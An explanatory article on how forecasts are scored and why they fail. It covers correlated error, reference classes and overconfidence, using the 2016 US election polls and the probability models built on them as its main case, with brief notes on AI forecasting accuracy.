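# What forecasters changed after the surprises of 2016, COVID-19 and rapid AI progress

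## How forecasts are scored and three ways they fail

Forecasting means stating in advance, usually as a number, how likely an event is or how large a quantity will be. Pollsters and election modellers forecast votes, and central banks forecast inflation. Epidemic modellers made weekly forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic, and a smaller group of people forecasts progress in artificial intelligence. Since 2016, forecasters in all these fields have missed badly in public, and post-mortems have followed. These are published accounts of why a forecast missed, written by the forecasters or by reviewers whom they or their institution appointed.

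After a large public miss, forecasters need to work out what kind of mistake they made, because the remedies differ. Forecasters who learned from the wrong past cases need other cases. If they all relied on one faulty source, adding more forecasters who use the same source won't help. Those whose central guess was reasonable but whose range was too narrow may only need a wider range. It is also possible that nobody made a mistake and something unlikely happened.

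### Putting a score on a probability

A probability forecast attaches a percentage to a yes-or-no event, such as a 70% chance of rain tomorrow. Checking whether 70% was the right number takes many such forecasts, because on any one day it either rains or stays dry. If it rains on about seven in ten of the days when a forecaster says 70%, the forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen.

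Calibration is not enough by itself. In a town where it rains three days in ten, a forecaster could say 30% every single day, have perfect calibration, and never help anyone decide about an umbrella. A score that also takes account of how well a forecaster tells one day from another came from the US Weather Bureau, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed squaring the gap between forecast and outcome. The usual modern version, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, sets out, writes the forecast as a number p between 0 and 1 and the outcome o as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The Brier score is the average of (p − o)² over all the forecasts. Lower is better, and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. For a forecast of 70%:

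If the event happens: (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
If it does not: (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

(Brier's original score added up the rain side and the no-rain side, so it ran from 0 to 2 and its figures are double the modern ones.)

A forecaster who says 70% for events that happen seven times in ten will average 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same forecaster says 90% to sound surer, the average worsens to 0.25, which is what someone who knows nothing gets by always saying 50%. Brier told weather forecasters that anyone who hoped to beat the system by writing down only zeros and ones, without the skill to justify them, was "fooling nobody but himself". In general, if events happen with frequency q and the forecaster always says p, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (p − q)². The choice of p doesn't affect the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. Forecasters therefore do best, on average,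 by stating what they really believe, and statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper.

A forecast can be scored only if people can agree on whether the event happened. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* gives the example of a 1964 prediction that a "central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. The decade in which that came true depends on whether "wide access" means access for thousands of people or billions.

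Scores also let tournament organisers identify good forecasters. Superforecasters are people selected for a record of unusually accurate probability forecasts in earlier tournaments. The best-known group came from geopolitical forecasting contests sponsored by the US intelligence community. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Superforecasters*, the organisers put the top 2% of first-year performers into elite teams, which beat every other group. Mellers and colleagues (2015) found in *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* that, for two years in a row, this group did not fall back towards the average, as people who score well by luck tend to do.

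AI systems have since matched or nearly matched top human forecasters. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters in accuracy, though the human forecasts in the comparison dated from 2024. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported that ten professional forecasters still finished ahead of the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, but by a margin far too small to tell from chance.

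### Three kinds of mistake

A reference class is the set of past cases a forecaster treats as comparable and uses to estimate a base rate or trend. If the class is a poor match for the case being forecast, the forecast can fail even when the arithmetic is right. For example, someone who has driven to the airport on a dozen Sunday mornings, always in about 35 minutes, might allow 40 minutes on a Friday evening and miss the plane because traffic is heavier.

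How much a poor reference class worsens a forecaster's score depends on how far conditions have moved. Brier advised forecasters with no skill at telling one day from another to state the past frequency of rain. In his ten worked cases it rained three times. On the modern scale, a constant forecast of 30% would have scored 0.21, and a constant 20%, taken from a slightly drier climate record, would have scored 0.22. But the penalty grows with the square of the gap between the forecast and the actual frequency. If the wet season arrives and it now rains seven days in ten, a forecaster who keeps saying 20% will average 0.46, far worse than the 0.25 from always saying 50%. Choosing a reference class is difficult because it isn't obvious which past cases are comparable, and a forecaster can often defend several classes that lead to different numbers.

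Correlated error is error that many forecasters share, so averaging their forecasts does not remove it. If five people weigh the same suitcase on a scale that reads two kilos light, the average of their readings is also two kilos light. *Forecasting* (2020), a broad survey of the field, recounts the classic case in polling. In 1936 the *Literary Digest* called the US presidential election wrongly from nearly 2.5 million responses, while George Gallup called it correctly from a small representative sample.

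A short formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose each of n forecasters has errors with variance s², so that s is the typical size of an error, and suppose the errors of any two forecasters have correlation r (0 if they are unrelated, 1 if they move in lockstep). The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n. The variance of that sum contains n terms of s² and n(n − 1) terms of rs², one for each ordered pair of forecasters. Dividing by n² gives

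variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

If 25 forecasters each have a typical error of 4 points and their errors are unrelated, their average has a variance of 16/25 = 0.64 and a typical error of 0.8 points. If r is 0.5, the variance is 16 × 13/25 = 8.32 and the typical error is about 2.9 points. Adding forecasters barely helps, because the variance falls only towards s²r, which here is 8, so even a million would have a typical error of about 2.8 points. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, made the general point that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to some smaller number of independent ones, which in this example is about two.

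Correlations this large, and larger, occur in practice. Diebold, Mora and Shin (2025), in *On the Wisdom of Crowds (of Economists)*, applied the same formula to the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly survey begun in 1968. They estimated r at about 0.8 for economic growth and 0.6 for inflation. For growth one quarter ahead, averaging five economists rather than using one cut the mean squared error by about 16%, and averaging fifteen increased the reduction to only about 18%. They also proved that the formula still describes the average group of a given size when some economists are better than others and some pairs are more alike, as long as it uses the average variance and sets r to the average covariance divided by that variance.

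AI models' errors may be more correlated than people's. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 resolved Metaculus questions to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found an average error correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 in earlier work on human crowds. The models were from the GPT-4o generation, which is now old. Part of the correlation is automatic, because all errors on a yes-or-no question are measured from the same outcome. If two sensible forecasters both give 20% to something that then happens, both miss by 80 points. The 0.77 therefore overstates the models' shared bias, but it is still a reason not to treat three chatbots as three independent opinions.

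Forecasters are overconfident when their probabilities are closer to 0 or 100%, or their ranges narrower, than their accuracy justifies. A plumber who quotes every job at "between £200 and £220" is overconfident if half the bills fall outside that range, even if the quotes are right on average. Brier tabulated 85 rain forecasts and found that when the forecaster put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time.

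Neglecting correlation can make a forecast overconfident. If an analyst assumes that errors are independent in the earlier example of 25 forecasters with r at 0.5, the analyst will announce a typical error of 0.8 points instead of the correct 2.9. Say the result then comes in 3 points away. With errors that follow the usual bell curve, a miss that large should happen less than once in 5,000 tries if the typical error is 0.8, but about three times in ten if it is 2.9. The public sees an overconfident forecast, though the cause is neglected correlation. To separate the causes of a miss, a reviewer has to check whether the forecasters' misses point the same way, count how many outcomes fell outside the stated ranges, and ask whether another set of past cases, available at the time, would have given a closer number.

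### How much a single miss proves

A forecaster who says 70% expects the event not to happen three times in ten, so one miss is ordinary. It does help in comparing rival forecasts. If another forecaster said 99%, the miss was thirty times more likely under the first forecast than under the second (30% against 1%), so it is strong evidence against the 99% forecast but only weak evidence against the 70% one. It would take a run of misses to discredit the 70% forecaster, because if the forecasts were accurate, five independent events forecast at 70% would all fail to happen only about once in 400 tries.

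For rare events, a long enough run of forecasts takes a very long time to collect. *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades* (Grimmer, Knox and Westwood, 2024) compares a forecaster who calls 75% of elections correctly with a pundit who flips a coin. After one election, the forecaster has only a 37.5% chance of being ahead. It takes 24 elections, or 96 years, for the forecaster to have a 95% chance of holding the better record, even under generous assumptions, including that the forecaster's skill never changes. Distinguishing a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives 89% from a rival who gives 85% takes 2,588 years. Grimmer, Knox and Westwood use these results to criticize forecasters who boast of their records, but a record too short to show that a method is good is usually also too short to show that it is bad.

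The direction of the misses is often more informative than the count of right and wrong calls. Absolute error is the size of the gap between forecast and result, while signed error also records its direction. Errors of +3, −3, +2 and −2 points have an average absolute error of 2.5 and an average signed error of zero. Errors of +3, +3, +2 and +2 have the same average absolute error, but their average signed error is also 2.5, so the forecaster has a lean. Without a lean, four misses in a row would all fall on the same side one time in eight, and six in a row one time in 32. Such a run is stronger evidence of a fault than any single miss, and a reviewer can look for its cause.

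The misses have to be independent, though. Forty polls of one election that all err in the same direction are closer to one miss than to forty, because whatever skewed one probably skewed the rest.

### The limits of a post-mortem

When a forecaster's record is too short to show how good the forecasts are, reviewers have to examine the method. Crane and Martin (2017), in *Rethinking probabilistic prediction in the wake of the 2016 U.S. presidential election*, propose doing this before the result is known, by asking whether the data are relevant, the model sound and the prediction valid. Hardly anyone does this; institutions commission post-mortems after a miss, when the reviewers already know the result.

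Knowing the outcome distorts the search for faults. Any complicated forecast has features that pointed the wrong way, and a reviewer who knows the outcome will find them. The same features were often present in years when the forecast did well, but people don't review forecasts that succeeded by luck. It helps to check whether anyone could have seen the fault beforehand, and whether correcting it would have worsened earlier forecasts that came out right.

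Forecasters who review their own work have reputations to protect. Crane and Martin write that some modellers blamed the polls after the 2016 US election, and compare this to a physicist blaming an electron, because understanding the polls was the modellers' job. Nate Silver, whose model had given Donald Trump roughly a 30% chance, called it "really good" in an interview quoted by Big Think. Another forecaster, who had given Hillary Clinton a 98% chance, wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the public was at best a disservice. Silver had an interest in defending his model, but he may have been right, since events with a 30% chance do happen. Outside reviewers are better placed to judge, although the institution under review generally chooses them and sets their questions.

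A modeller can nearly always adjust a model until it would have got the last event right, so a good fit to that event is weak evidence that a change improved the model. It matters more whether the forecasters adopted the change or only recommended it in a report, and whether their next forecast did better on an outcome that nobody knew when they made the change. Even a better forecast is a single result, and the next event may just have been easier to predict. The improvement is more convincing if the fault identified in the post-mortem shrinks, for example if polls that had leaned one way stop leaning, than if the forecasters only name the right winner.

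## What went wrong with the 2016 US election polls

On 8 November 2016 Donald Trump, the Republican candidate, won the US presidency after most polls had put Hillary Clinton, the Democrat, ahead. Electoral votes decide the winner, and states nearly always give all of theirs to the candidate who comes first there. Trump won states worth 306 electoral votes to Clinton's 232, although her share of the national vote was 2.1 percentage points higher. Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, which had all voted Democratic in the previous six presidential elections, were enough to tip the result. Polls had Clinton narrowly ahead in each, but Trump won them by a combined 77,744 votes out of more than 13.8 million.

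In the spring of 2016, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), the leading US organisation of survey researchers, convened a committee to write a technical report on the accuracy of that year's polls. Its chair, Courtney Kennedy, recalled in Pew Research Center's *Q&A* (2017) that by about midnight on election night it was clear the committee also had to explain why polls had underestimated Trump. Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues published the report, *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States*, in May 2017. A journal article with almost the same title (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2018) later updated some of the evidence.

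### The committee and its data

The committee's thirteen members included academics and people from Pew, Gallup, YouGov, SurveyMonkey and the *Washington Post*. Several had run polls that the committee was reviewing. They knew the data thoroughly, but they also had a stake in finding that polling was basically sound.

The committee took the results of hundreds of polls from public databases. Nine polling operations, some of them committee members' employers, also supplied the individual interviews behind their polls. The databases often lacked details such as how a firm had adjusted its sample, so members searched press releases by hand and wrote to the pollsters. Of the 46 organisations they approached, only 23 replied. By the time of the journal article, they had approached 59, of which 35 had given at least partial information.

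Most of the missing data was from firms that poll with automated calls, in which a recorded voice asks the questions. These firms were involved in about 40% of state polls, and none of them shared its interviews, so the committee had to judge much of state polling without that data.

### National polls and state polls

The committee measured a poll's error as the difference between the lead it showed and the lead in the actual vote. If a poll has Clinton ahead by 6 points and Trump wins by 1, the signed error is 7 points towards Clinton.

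By this measure the national polls did well. The final polls had Clinton ahead by about 3 points on average, and she won the popular vote by 2. Their average absolute error was 2.2 points, half the average of 4.4 since 1936. State polls were much worse. Across 423 of them the average absolute error was 5.1 points, compared with 3.2 to 4.6 in the previous four elections, and they overstated Clinton's margin by an average of 3.0 points. In Wisconsin every poll in the last two weeks had Clinton ahead, by 2 to 12 points.

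Some *New York Times* analysts suspected that the national polls had been right by luck, because they underestimated Trump in white working-class states and overestimated him in liberal states with many Hispanic voters. Kennedy and colleagues checked this by splitting four national surveys by region, and concluded that the surveys as a whole did not fit the theory. Only the ABC News/*Washington Post* poll showed both errors, with Trump's margin 4 points too low in the working-class states and 2 points too high in the liberal ones. Some of the regional samples were tiny (CNN's had 123 people in the working-class states), but SurveyMonkey, with more than 70,000 interviews in all, was 3 points too favourable to Clinton in the working-class states and exactly right in the liberal ones.

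Money explains some of the difference between national and state polls. A national phone poll with live professional interviewers cost close to $100,000, while an automated or online poll cost perhaps $5,000 to $15,000. State polls were half as likely as national ones to use live interviewers.

### Voters who decided late

A poll taken ten days before an election can be accurate that day and still miss the result if undecided voters then mostly choose the same candidate. In the exit poll, a survey of people who had just voted, about 13% of voters in the key states said they had decided in the final week. In Wisconsin, where the share was 14%, these late deciders chose Trump over Clinton by 59% to 30%, while those who had decided earlier preferred Clinton by 2 points. If the late deciders had voted like everyone else, Trump's margin there would have been 0.14 × (29 + 2) = 4.3 points smaller.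 The effect was smaller in the other key states.

| | Average poll error towards Clinton | Decided in the final week | Trump's lead among them | Trump's gain from late deciders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 6.5 points | 14% | 29 points | 4.3 points |
| Pennsylvania | 4.2 | 15% | 17 | 2.3 |
| Michigan | 3.5 | 13% | 11 | 1.4 |
| National | 1.3 | 13% | 3 | 0.8 |

The gain in the last column is largest where the polls missed by most, but it leaves a good part of each state's error unexplained. It probably also overstates the effect, since the polls date from the final 13 days and would have captured some of these decisions.

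People also misremember when they decided, so the committee turned to a study in which Pew interviewed the same voters before and after the election. About 11% gave a different answer the second time, which is normal. In earlier elections these switchers had split fairly evenly, never favouring either side by more than 7 points, but in 2016 they favoured Trump by 16. This cut Clinton's lead among everyone in the study from 6 points to 4. Only 135 people had switched, though, so the 16-point margin could easily be off by a dozen points either way. Another reason for doubt is that people tend to over-report having voted for the winner, as Cohn (2017) noted in *A 2016 Review*, a *New York Times* analysis.

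It is less clear why late deciders went to Trump. Many people blamed a letter of 28 October in which the FBI's director announced a review of new evidence about Clinton's emails. The committee estimated that Clinton immediately lost about 2 points because of the letter, but the effect faded before election day, and her lead had begun shrinking several days before the letter. As many as 12% of voters were still uncommitted going into election day, according to the forecasting site Votamatic. *Polling bias and undecided voter allocations* (2017), a statistical study of the elections from 2004 to 2016, attributes a sizeable part of the unusual polling bias in 2016 to these voters.

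### Too many graduates

People with more education are more likely to answer surveys. Pollsters can correct for this by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches known facts about the population.

In a hypothetical state, 40% of voters are graduates. Graduates prefer candidate A by 60% to 40%, and other voters prefer candidate B by 55% to 45%. The true result is a 2-point win for A, because 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 10 = 2. A pollster interviews 1,000 people, including 500 graduates. Of the graduates, 300 choose A and 200 choose B. Of the others, 225 choose A and 275 choose B. The raw totals are 525 to 475, a 5-point lead for A.

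To fix this, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.8 of a person (40% divided by 50%) and each non-graduate as 1.2 (60% divided by 50%). A then has 300 × 0.8 + 225 × 1.2 = 510, B has 490, and the lead is back to 2 points. In general,

error in the lead = (graduates' share of the sample − their share of voters) × (A's lead among graduates − A's lead among non-graduates).

Here that is 0.10 × (20 + 10) = 3 points. A bigger sample doesn't help, because neither factor depends on how many people the pollster interviews.

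If graduates and non-graduates vote alike, the second bracket is zero and having too many graduates in the sample doesn't bias the poll. US pollsters had been in roughly this position for years. In 2012 both the least and the most educated voters backed Barack Obama, so the extra postgraduates in the samples roughly made up for the missing people who had left school early. In 2016 support for Clinton rose with every step up in education. Cohn estimated that failing to weight by education added about 4 points to Clinton's lead in a typical national poll.

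Only 18% of polls in Michigan, 27% in Wisconsin and 33% in Pennsylvania weighted by education, compared with 52% of national polls. These shares are based on the assumption that firms that didn't disclose their method didn't weight by education, as was true of nearly all similar firms that disclosed theirs. Many state pollsters drew their samples from lists of registered voters, which don't record education, and some never asked respondents about it.

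After the election, two university pollsters reweighted their own polls by education. The University of New Hampshire's final poll had Clinton 11 points ahead in that state. Reweighting produced a tie, and Clinton won by 0.4 points. Michigan State University's poll had her 17 points ahead in Michigan. Reweighting cut that lead to 10 points, but Trump won the state by 0.2. The university had done most of its interviews before mid-October, so its poll also missed the late movement.

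Evidence from other polls is more mixed. Among five online pollsters that covered the same seven contests, the three that weighted by education were no more accurate than the two that didn't. In the Upper Midwest, automated polls that reported education had at least 10 points too many graduates. Yet polls that used only automated calls had the smallest average error of any type in the battleground states, 2.7 points. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that a second bias helped them. US law bars automated calls to mobile phones, so these polls mostly missed the younger and more Democratic voters who had no landline, and turnout among those voters was not especially high in 2016. The same method had done worse than the others in 2008 and 2012.

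Weighting by education also works only if the non-graduates who answer a poll vote like those who don't. Cohn pointed out that three well-regarded pollsters did weight by education in Wisconsin and Pennsylvania and still had Clinton ahead by 4 to 6 points near the end of the campaign. Analysts at Civis Analytics, a Democratic data firm, thought that Trump's voters were less involved in civic life and so less willing to talk to pollsters. To test for this, the committee checked whether polls had too few people from strongly pro-Trump counties. Counties that Trump won by 40 points or more hold 13% of the population, and they supplied 13% of Pew's respondents and 16% of CNN's. This is somewhat reassuring, but the people who answered in those counties may have liked Trump less than their neighbours did.

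### "Shy" Trump voters

Another popular theory was that Trump's supporters did answer the polls but were embarrassed to admit their choice. If so, Trump should have done worse in polls with a human interviewer. In the battleground states, online polls, the largest group, instead underestimated Trump's margin by 3.2 points on average, compared with 1.6 for live phone polls. The polling firm Morning Consult also randomly assigned people to answer by phone or online. Clinton led by 5 points on the phone and 3 online, a difference small enough to be chance.

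The committee also compared Trump with Republicans running for the Senate, whom voters had less reason to be shy about supporting. In 24 live phone polls, Trump beat his polls by 1.4 points and the Senate candidates beat theirs by 1.3. This suggests polls were missing Republicans in general.

Coppock (2017), in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, tested the theory that some Trump supporters hid their preference from pollsters. The study used a list experiment, which lets people admit to something without revealing it to anyone. Half of 5,290 adults saw three statements about how they would vote on various policies and reported only how many applied to them. The other half saw the same list plus a statement that they would vote for Trump. The second group's average count was about 0.3 higher, which implies that 29.6% supported Trump. When asked directly, 32.5% had said so. Hidden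 support would have made the direct figure the lower of the two, but the standard error of the difference, which a later *Errata* note gives as 3.3 points, is too large to exclude a couple of points of hidden support.

The main dissent came from Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017), whose *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls* argued that some Trump supporters hid their preference from pollsters. About 20% of people in their October surveys named neither main candidate. When pressed to say which of the two was more truthful, enough of them chose Trump that counting them as his voters brought his share within a point of the final result. Trump also trailed the Republican Senate candidates in 10 of 14 state polls from October, and Enns and colleagues objected that the committee had compared only polls from the last two weeks. They concede that the people who chose Trump on the truthfulness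 question may have been late deciders who already leaned towards him. They also expect that hidden supporters were stating their preference by the end of the campaign, so their theory applies mostly to the October polls and does little to explain the misses in the final ones.

### Turnout and ballot order

Pollsters have to guess who will vote, and many rely on turnout in the previous election. Turnout among Black Americans, who overwhelmingly supported Clinton, fell by 7 points between 2012 and 2016, so relying on 2012 could overstate her support. In CNN's last Florida poll, for example, adjustment raised the Black share of the sample from 10% to 14%. The raw figures matched the result, but the adjusted ones were 3 points too favourable to Clinton. In North Carolina, however, CNN's model of likely voters improved its poll, and across the polls that the committee could examine the effects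 were small and inconsistent. Kennedy and colleagues concluded in the journal article that turnout had clearly shifted in Trump's favour, but that the evidence against the turnout models was mixed.

Ballot order mattered least. Trump's name came first on every ballot in Michigan, Wisconsin and Florida, and one study found that being listed first gives a candidate about 0.3 points. That could have decided Michigan, but it is small compared with the average error of 3.6 points in battleground polls. The journal article left ballot order out.

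### A shared error

The main failure was correlated error. Polls in the key states were wrong in the same direction, often for shared reasons, so averaging them could not remove the error. Part of this error came from a poor choice of reference class. Andrew Smith, who ran the New Hampshire poll, told Jacobson (2018), in *How trustworthy are the polls*, that weighting by education "had never been an issue". That was true of the elections Smith had in mind, but not of 2016. Pollsters could have anticipated the problem, since they knew that graduates answer more surveys and the press had reported Trump's strength among people without degrees. Weighting could not have corrected for a late swing. Many polls showed a close race, and overconfidence was more a fault of the forecasts built on them, which put Clinton's chances at anywhere from 71% to over 99%.

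The committee did not think polls permanently favoured one party. State polls had leaned about 2 points towards the Republicans in 2000 and 2012, hardly at all in 2004 and 2008, and 3 points towards the Democrats in 2016. Kennedy and colleagues called the direction of the error in any given election "tantamount to a coin flip". That was a fair reading in 2017, though five elections are too few to prove it. Polls underestimated Trump again in 2020, by 3.9 points nationally according to *Why Do Polls Fail?* (2021). *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll* (2026) reports that an average of 25 polls in 2024 had the Democrat, Kamala Harris, ahead by 1.6 points, and that Trump won the popular vote by 1.5. Three errors in the same direction don't refute the committee on their own, since a fair coin lands on the same side three times in a row one time in four, but Trump was the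 Republican candidate in all three elections.

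## The 2016 win probabilities and errors shared between states

Kennedy and colleagues reported win probabilities for Clinton ranging from 71% to over 99%, all based on largely the same polls. The lowest came from FiveThirtyEight, the site Nate Silver edited. Drew Linzer's site Votamatic gave her 88% and HuffPost gave her 98%. The neuroscientist Sam Wang, who ran the Princeton Election Consortium, gave her 93% by one calculation and 99% by another. Yet in Votamatic's *The forecasts were wrong. Trump won. What happened?*, Linzer pointed out that every poll-based model had the same best guess, a Clinton win with 323 electoral votes. The forecasters disagreed about how wrong the polls could be, and especially about whether they could be wrong in many states at once.

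### From state polls to a probability

A candidate needs 270 of the 538 electoral votes to win. A modeller usually starts by averaging each state's polls to estimate the lead there. Some also use "fundamentals", such as economic growth and the president's approval rating, which help to predict elections even without polls of how people plan to vote.

The modeller then decides how large the error in each estimated lead might be. Part of it is sampling error, which arises because each poll interviews only about a thousand people. Averaging many polls shrinks that part to a fraction of a percentage point. The rest is systematic error, which a state's polls share, so averaging cannot remove it. A computer draws a random error for every state, adds it to the lead, assigns the electoral votes and records the winner. It repeats this tens of thousands of times, and Clinton's win probability is the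 share of runs in which she reaches 270 electoral votes.

The win probability depends heavily on how the computer draws the errors. Suppose Clinton leads by 3 points in each of three states, and the error in each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation (typical size) of 5 points. She loses a state if the error goes against her by more than 3 points, which has a 27% chance of happening. If the errors are independent, the probability that she loses all three is 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.27, or about 2%.

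Now split each error into a part that all three states share, with a standard deviation of 4, and a part that belongs to one state alone, with a standard deviation of 3. Variances add, and 16 + 9 = 25, so the error in any one state still has a standard deviation of 5. Clinton's chance of losing any particular state is still 27%, but the states now tend to fall together:

| Shared error | Clinton's real lead in each state, before its own error | Chance she loses a given state | Chance she loses all three |
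|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 points | 16% | 0.4% |
| 4 points against her | −1 | 63% | 25% |
| 8 points against her | −5 | 95% | 86% |

The overall probability is the average of the last column over every possible shared error, with each counted according to how likely it is:

P(loses all three) = ∫ Φ((−3 − s)/3)³ f(s) ds.

Here s is the shared error, positive when it favours Clinton, f is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 4, and Φ(x) is the chance that a standard bell-curve draw falls below x. The result is about 11%, more than five times the figure for independent errors. If the errors in the three states were always identical, it would be 27%.

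Shared error also raises Clinton's chance of winning all three states, from 38% to 54%. It makes lopsided results more likely for either candidate, which matters most to one who trails narrowly in several states and needs them all, as Trump did in 2016. Chernov, Elenev and Song (2025) found that ignoring correlations between states can shift a candidate's win probability in the 2024 election by more than 10 points.

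### How much shared error the forecasters allowed

Wang summed up the race in a single number, the Meta-Margin, which is how far all the state polls would have to move together to make the Electoral College a toss-up. On the eve of the election it was 1.1 points in Clinton's favour. He had set the systematic error in his script below 1 point. If errors follow a bell curve, a 1.1-point lead gives a 93% chance of winning when the typical error is 0.75 points, but only a 71% chance when it is 2 points.

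Wang estimated that FiveThirtyEight's allowance corresponded to about 4 points. Silver's team also modelled how errors in one state related to errors in others. HuffPost's model used only polls, which it combined into a trend for each state. The person who ran it assumed the polls would be right overall, because they kept showing Clinton ahead in the states she needed.

The accurate forecasts of 2012 were poor evidence that state polling errors were independent. Quanta Magazine (2016) attributed those forecasts to independent errors and the misses of 2016 to correlated ones, but the state polls of 2012 had also leaned, by about 2 points towards the Republicans. Obama was ahead, so a shared error that hid part of his lead did not change the predicted winner.

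### The modellers' own accounts

On election night, Wang (2016) wrote in *Looking ahead* that he had underestimated the correlated error by a factor of five, and added, "Polls failed, and I amplified that failure." That December, on the Princeton Election Consortium (2016) site, he explained that the setting for this error had seemed minor when he built the model in the summer. He had used 3 points earlier in the campaign and programmed the figure to shrink as election day approached, which raised Clinton's probability even when her lead did not grow. He also told Pacific Standard's *Meet a Polling Analyst Who Got the 2016 Election Totally Wrong* that he had wrongly expected the final weeks to be as stable as the summer and had misjudged how much uncertainty undecided and third-party voters added.

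Before the 2020 election, a *New York Times* reporter asked Wang what had gone wrong. In his reply, which the Princeton Election Consortium published, he said that by October 2016 it had seemed inappropriate to change the assumed error suddenly. An assumed error of 2 points would have given Clinton a 68% chance of winning, and he planned to make 2 points the minimum for 2020.

This post-mortem is unusually precise because it identifies the faulty assumption and gives the forecast that a better one would have produced. The remedy was less convincing. Wang's new minimum for systematic error was 2 points, but he had put the 2016 error at 4 points in Princeton Election Consortium's *Politics & Polls #20*, and the national polls of 2020 understated Trump by 3.9 points.

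In its post-mortem, HuffPost called the result a black swan, an extreme event that nobody could have expected. It blamed the data and argued that "the model structure wasn't the problem." That is hard to accept, because a model that treats the polls as right on average already contains a bad assumption about shared error. HuffPost did concede that Silver had been right to warn of polling errors that all point the same way. Days before the vote, its staff had attacked him for giving Trump too much of a chance.

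Linzer tested whether a few bad pollsters had misled his model. He removed the two firms that had supplied the most polls, 29% of the total, but the results barely changed because the error was spread across the industry. He maintained that no reasonable model based on polls could have predicted a Trump victory, though he agreed that the large number of undecided voters should have made most forecasts, including his own, less certain.

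The statistician Andrew Gelman and his colleague Pierre-Antoine Kremp made a subtler mistake. Their model included correlations between states, but when they updated it with early-voting tallies, they treated the errors in those tallies as independent, as Gelman (2016) admitted in *Election forecasting updating error*. This was enough to push their forecast close to 100%.

Silver thought most of the fault lay elsewhere. In early 2017 he published a series of articles on why the result had surprised so many people, and Mediaite's *Nate Silver Concludes That 'There Really is an Elite Media Bubble'* covered the one about newsrooms. He set out his main argument in Harvard Gazette's *The puzzle in politics and polling* (2017). People had treated the unusually stable 2012 race as normal, he said, in effect using a reference class of one or two quiet elections. Clinton led by about 46% to 43% in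 the final national averages, which left far more voters to win over than Obama's 49% to 46%. Journalists in liberal cities also read mixed evidence as pointing to a Clinton win. Silver did not plan to change his general election model and joked that others should copy it. He admitted misjudging the Republican primaries, where he had no formal model and doubted Trump for months while the polls showed him ahead.

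Silver's defenders replied to critics that an event with a 29% chance had happened. Nautilus accepted this as technically correct, but objected that small differences in the assumed error change the odds a lot. In its example, a model that gave Clinton a 70% chance would have given her 47% if its makers had known how far off the Michigan polls were, and one that gave her 99% would have given her 37%. The example shows that a win probability means little unless readers know what error the model assumes, though it doesn't show that 70% was a bad forecast, because nobody could have known the Michigan error before the vote.

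The reply works for FiveThirtyEight but not for HuffPost. FiveThirtyEight gave Trump a 29% chance and HuffPost gave him 2%, so his victory was about fifteen times as likely under FiveThirtyEight's forecast. BuzzFeed News' *Grading The 2016 Election Forecasts* (2016) compared the forecasters after the last state had certified its count. It found FiveThirtyEight less wrong than others, though a forecaster who had said 50% would have scored better still. The best support for Silver's figure, a 71% chance for Clinton, is that Wang arrived at 68% after correcting his own mistake.

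### Fatter tails and more correlation

In 2020 Gelman worked with G. Elliott Morris, a data journalist at *The Economist*, and Merlin Heidemanns on the magazine's forecast. *An Updated Dynamic Bayesian Forecasting Model for the 2020 Election* (Heidemanns, Gelman and Morris, 2020) describes their model, which combined fundamentals with state and national polls and included terms for errors other than sampling error. Within weeks of its release, the model gave Joe Biden a 99% chance of winning the popular vote. The modellers thought this was too high. They found bugs in the code and increased the correlation between states, and the corrected figure was 98% (Gelman, Hullman and colleagues, 2020, *Information, incentives, and goals in election forecasts*).

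*The Economist*'s modellers then checked how their model would have done in 2008, 2012 and 2016. If a model's 95% ranges are right, about 5% of results should fall outside them. They reported in *Calibration problem in tails of our election forecast* that nearly 10% of the 150 state results fell outside, and a few were three or four standard deviations from the forecast. The misses went in both directions, so one bad election could not explain them all.

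The likely cause was the bell curve, which makes extreme errors very rare. A t-distribution has a similar shape in the middle but fatter tails, which make extreme errors more likely. By late October 2020, a tied popular vote was about three standard deviations from the model's estimate for Biden. The chance of a result at least that bad for him is about 0.1% on a bell curve and 2% on a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom, a common fat-tailed choice. In *Concerns with our Economist election forecast*, the modellers regretted using the bell curve. They had tried both in the summer, when Biden's chances were about 85%, and kept the bell curve because it was simpler and the choice made little difference. The choice mattered more once his chances reached 95%. The final forecast was 96%, and in *So, what's with that claim that Biden has a 96% chance* (2020) they listed reasons to doubt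 it, including mistakes in the code and events the model left out.

FiveThirtyEight had fatter tails, which caused a different problem. *Reverse-engineering the problematic tail behavior of the Fivethirtyeight presidential election forecast* (2020) pointed out that in the simulations where Trump won California, he won the election only 60% of the time. In reality, he could hardly win such a Democratic state without a national landslide. Gelman suspected that FiveThirtyEight had given each state its own independent fat-tailed error, so that an extreme result in one state revealed little about the rest. Independent errors also cancel out across 50 states, so modellers must make each state's range implausibly wide to keep the national range sensible. To allow for a repeat of 2016, a model needs fat tails in the error that states share.

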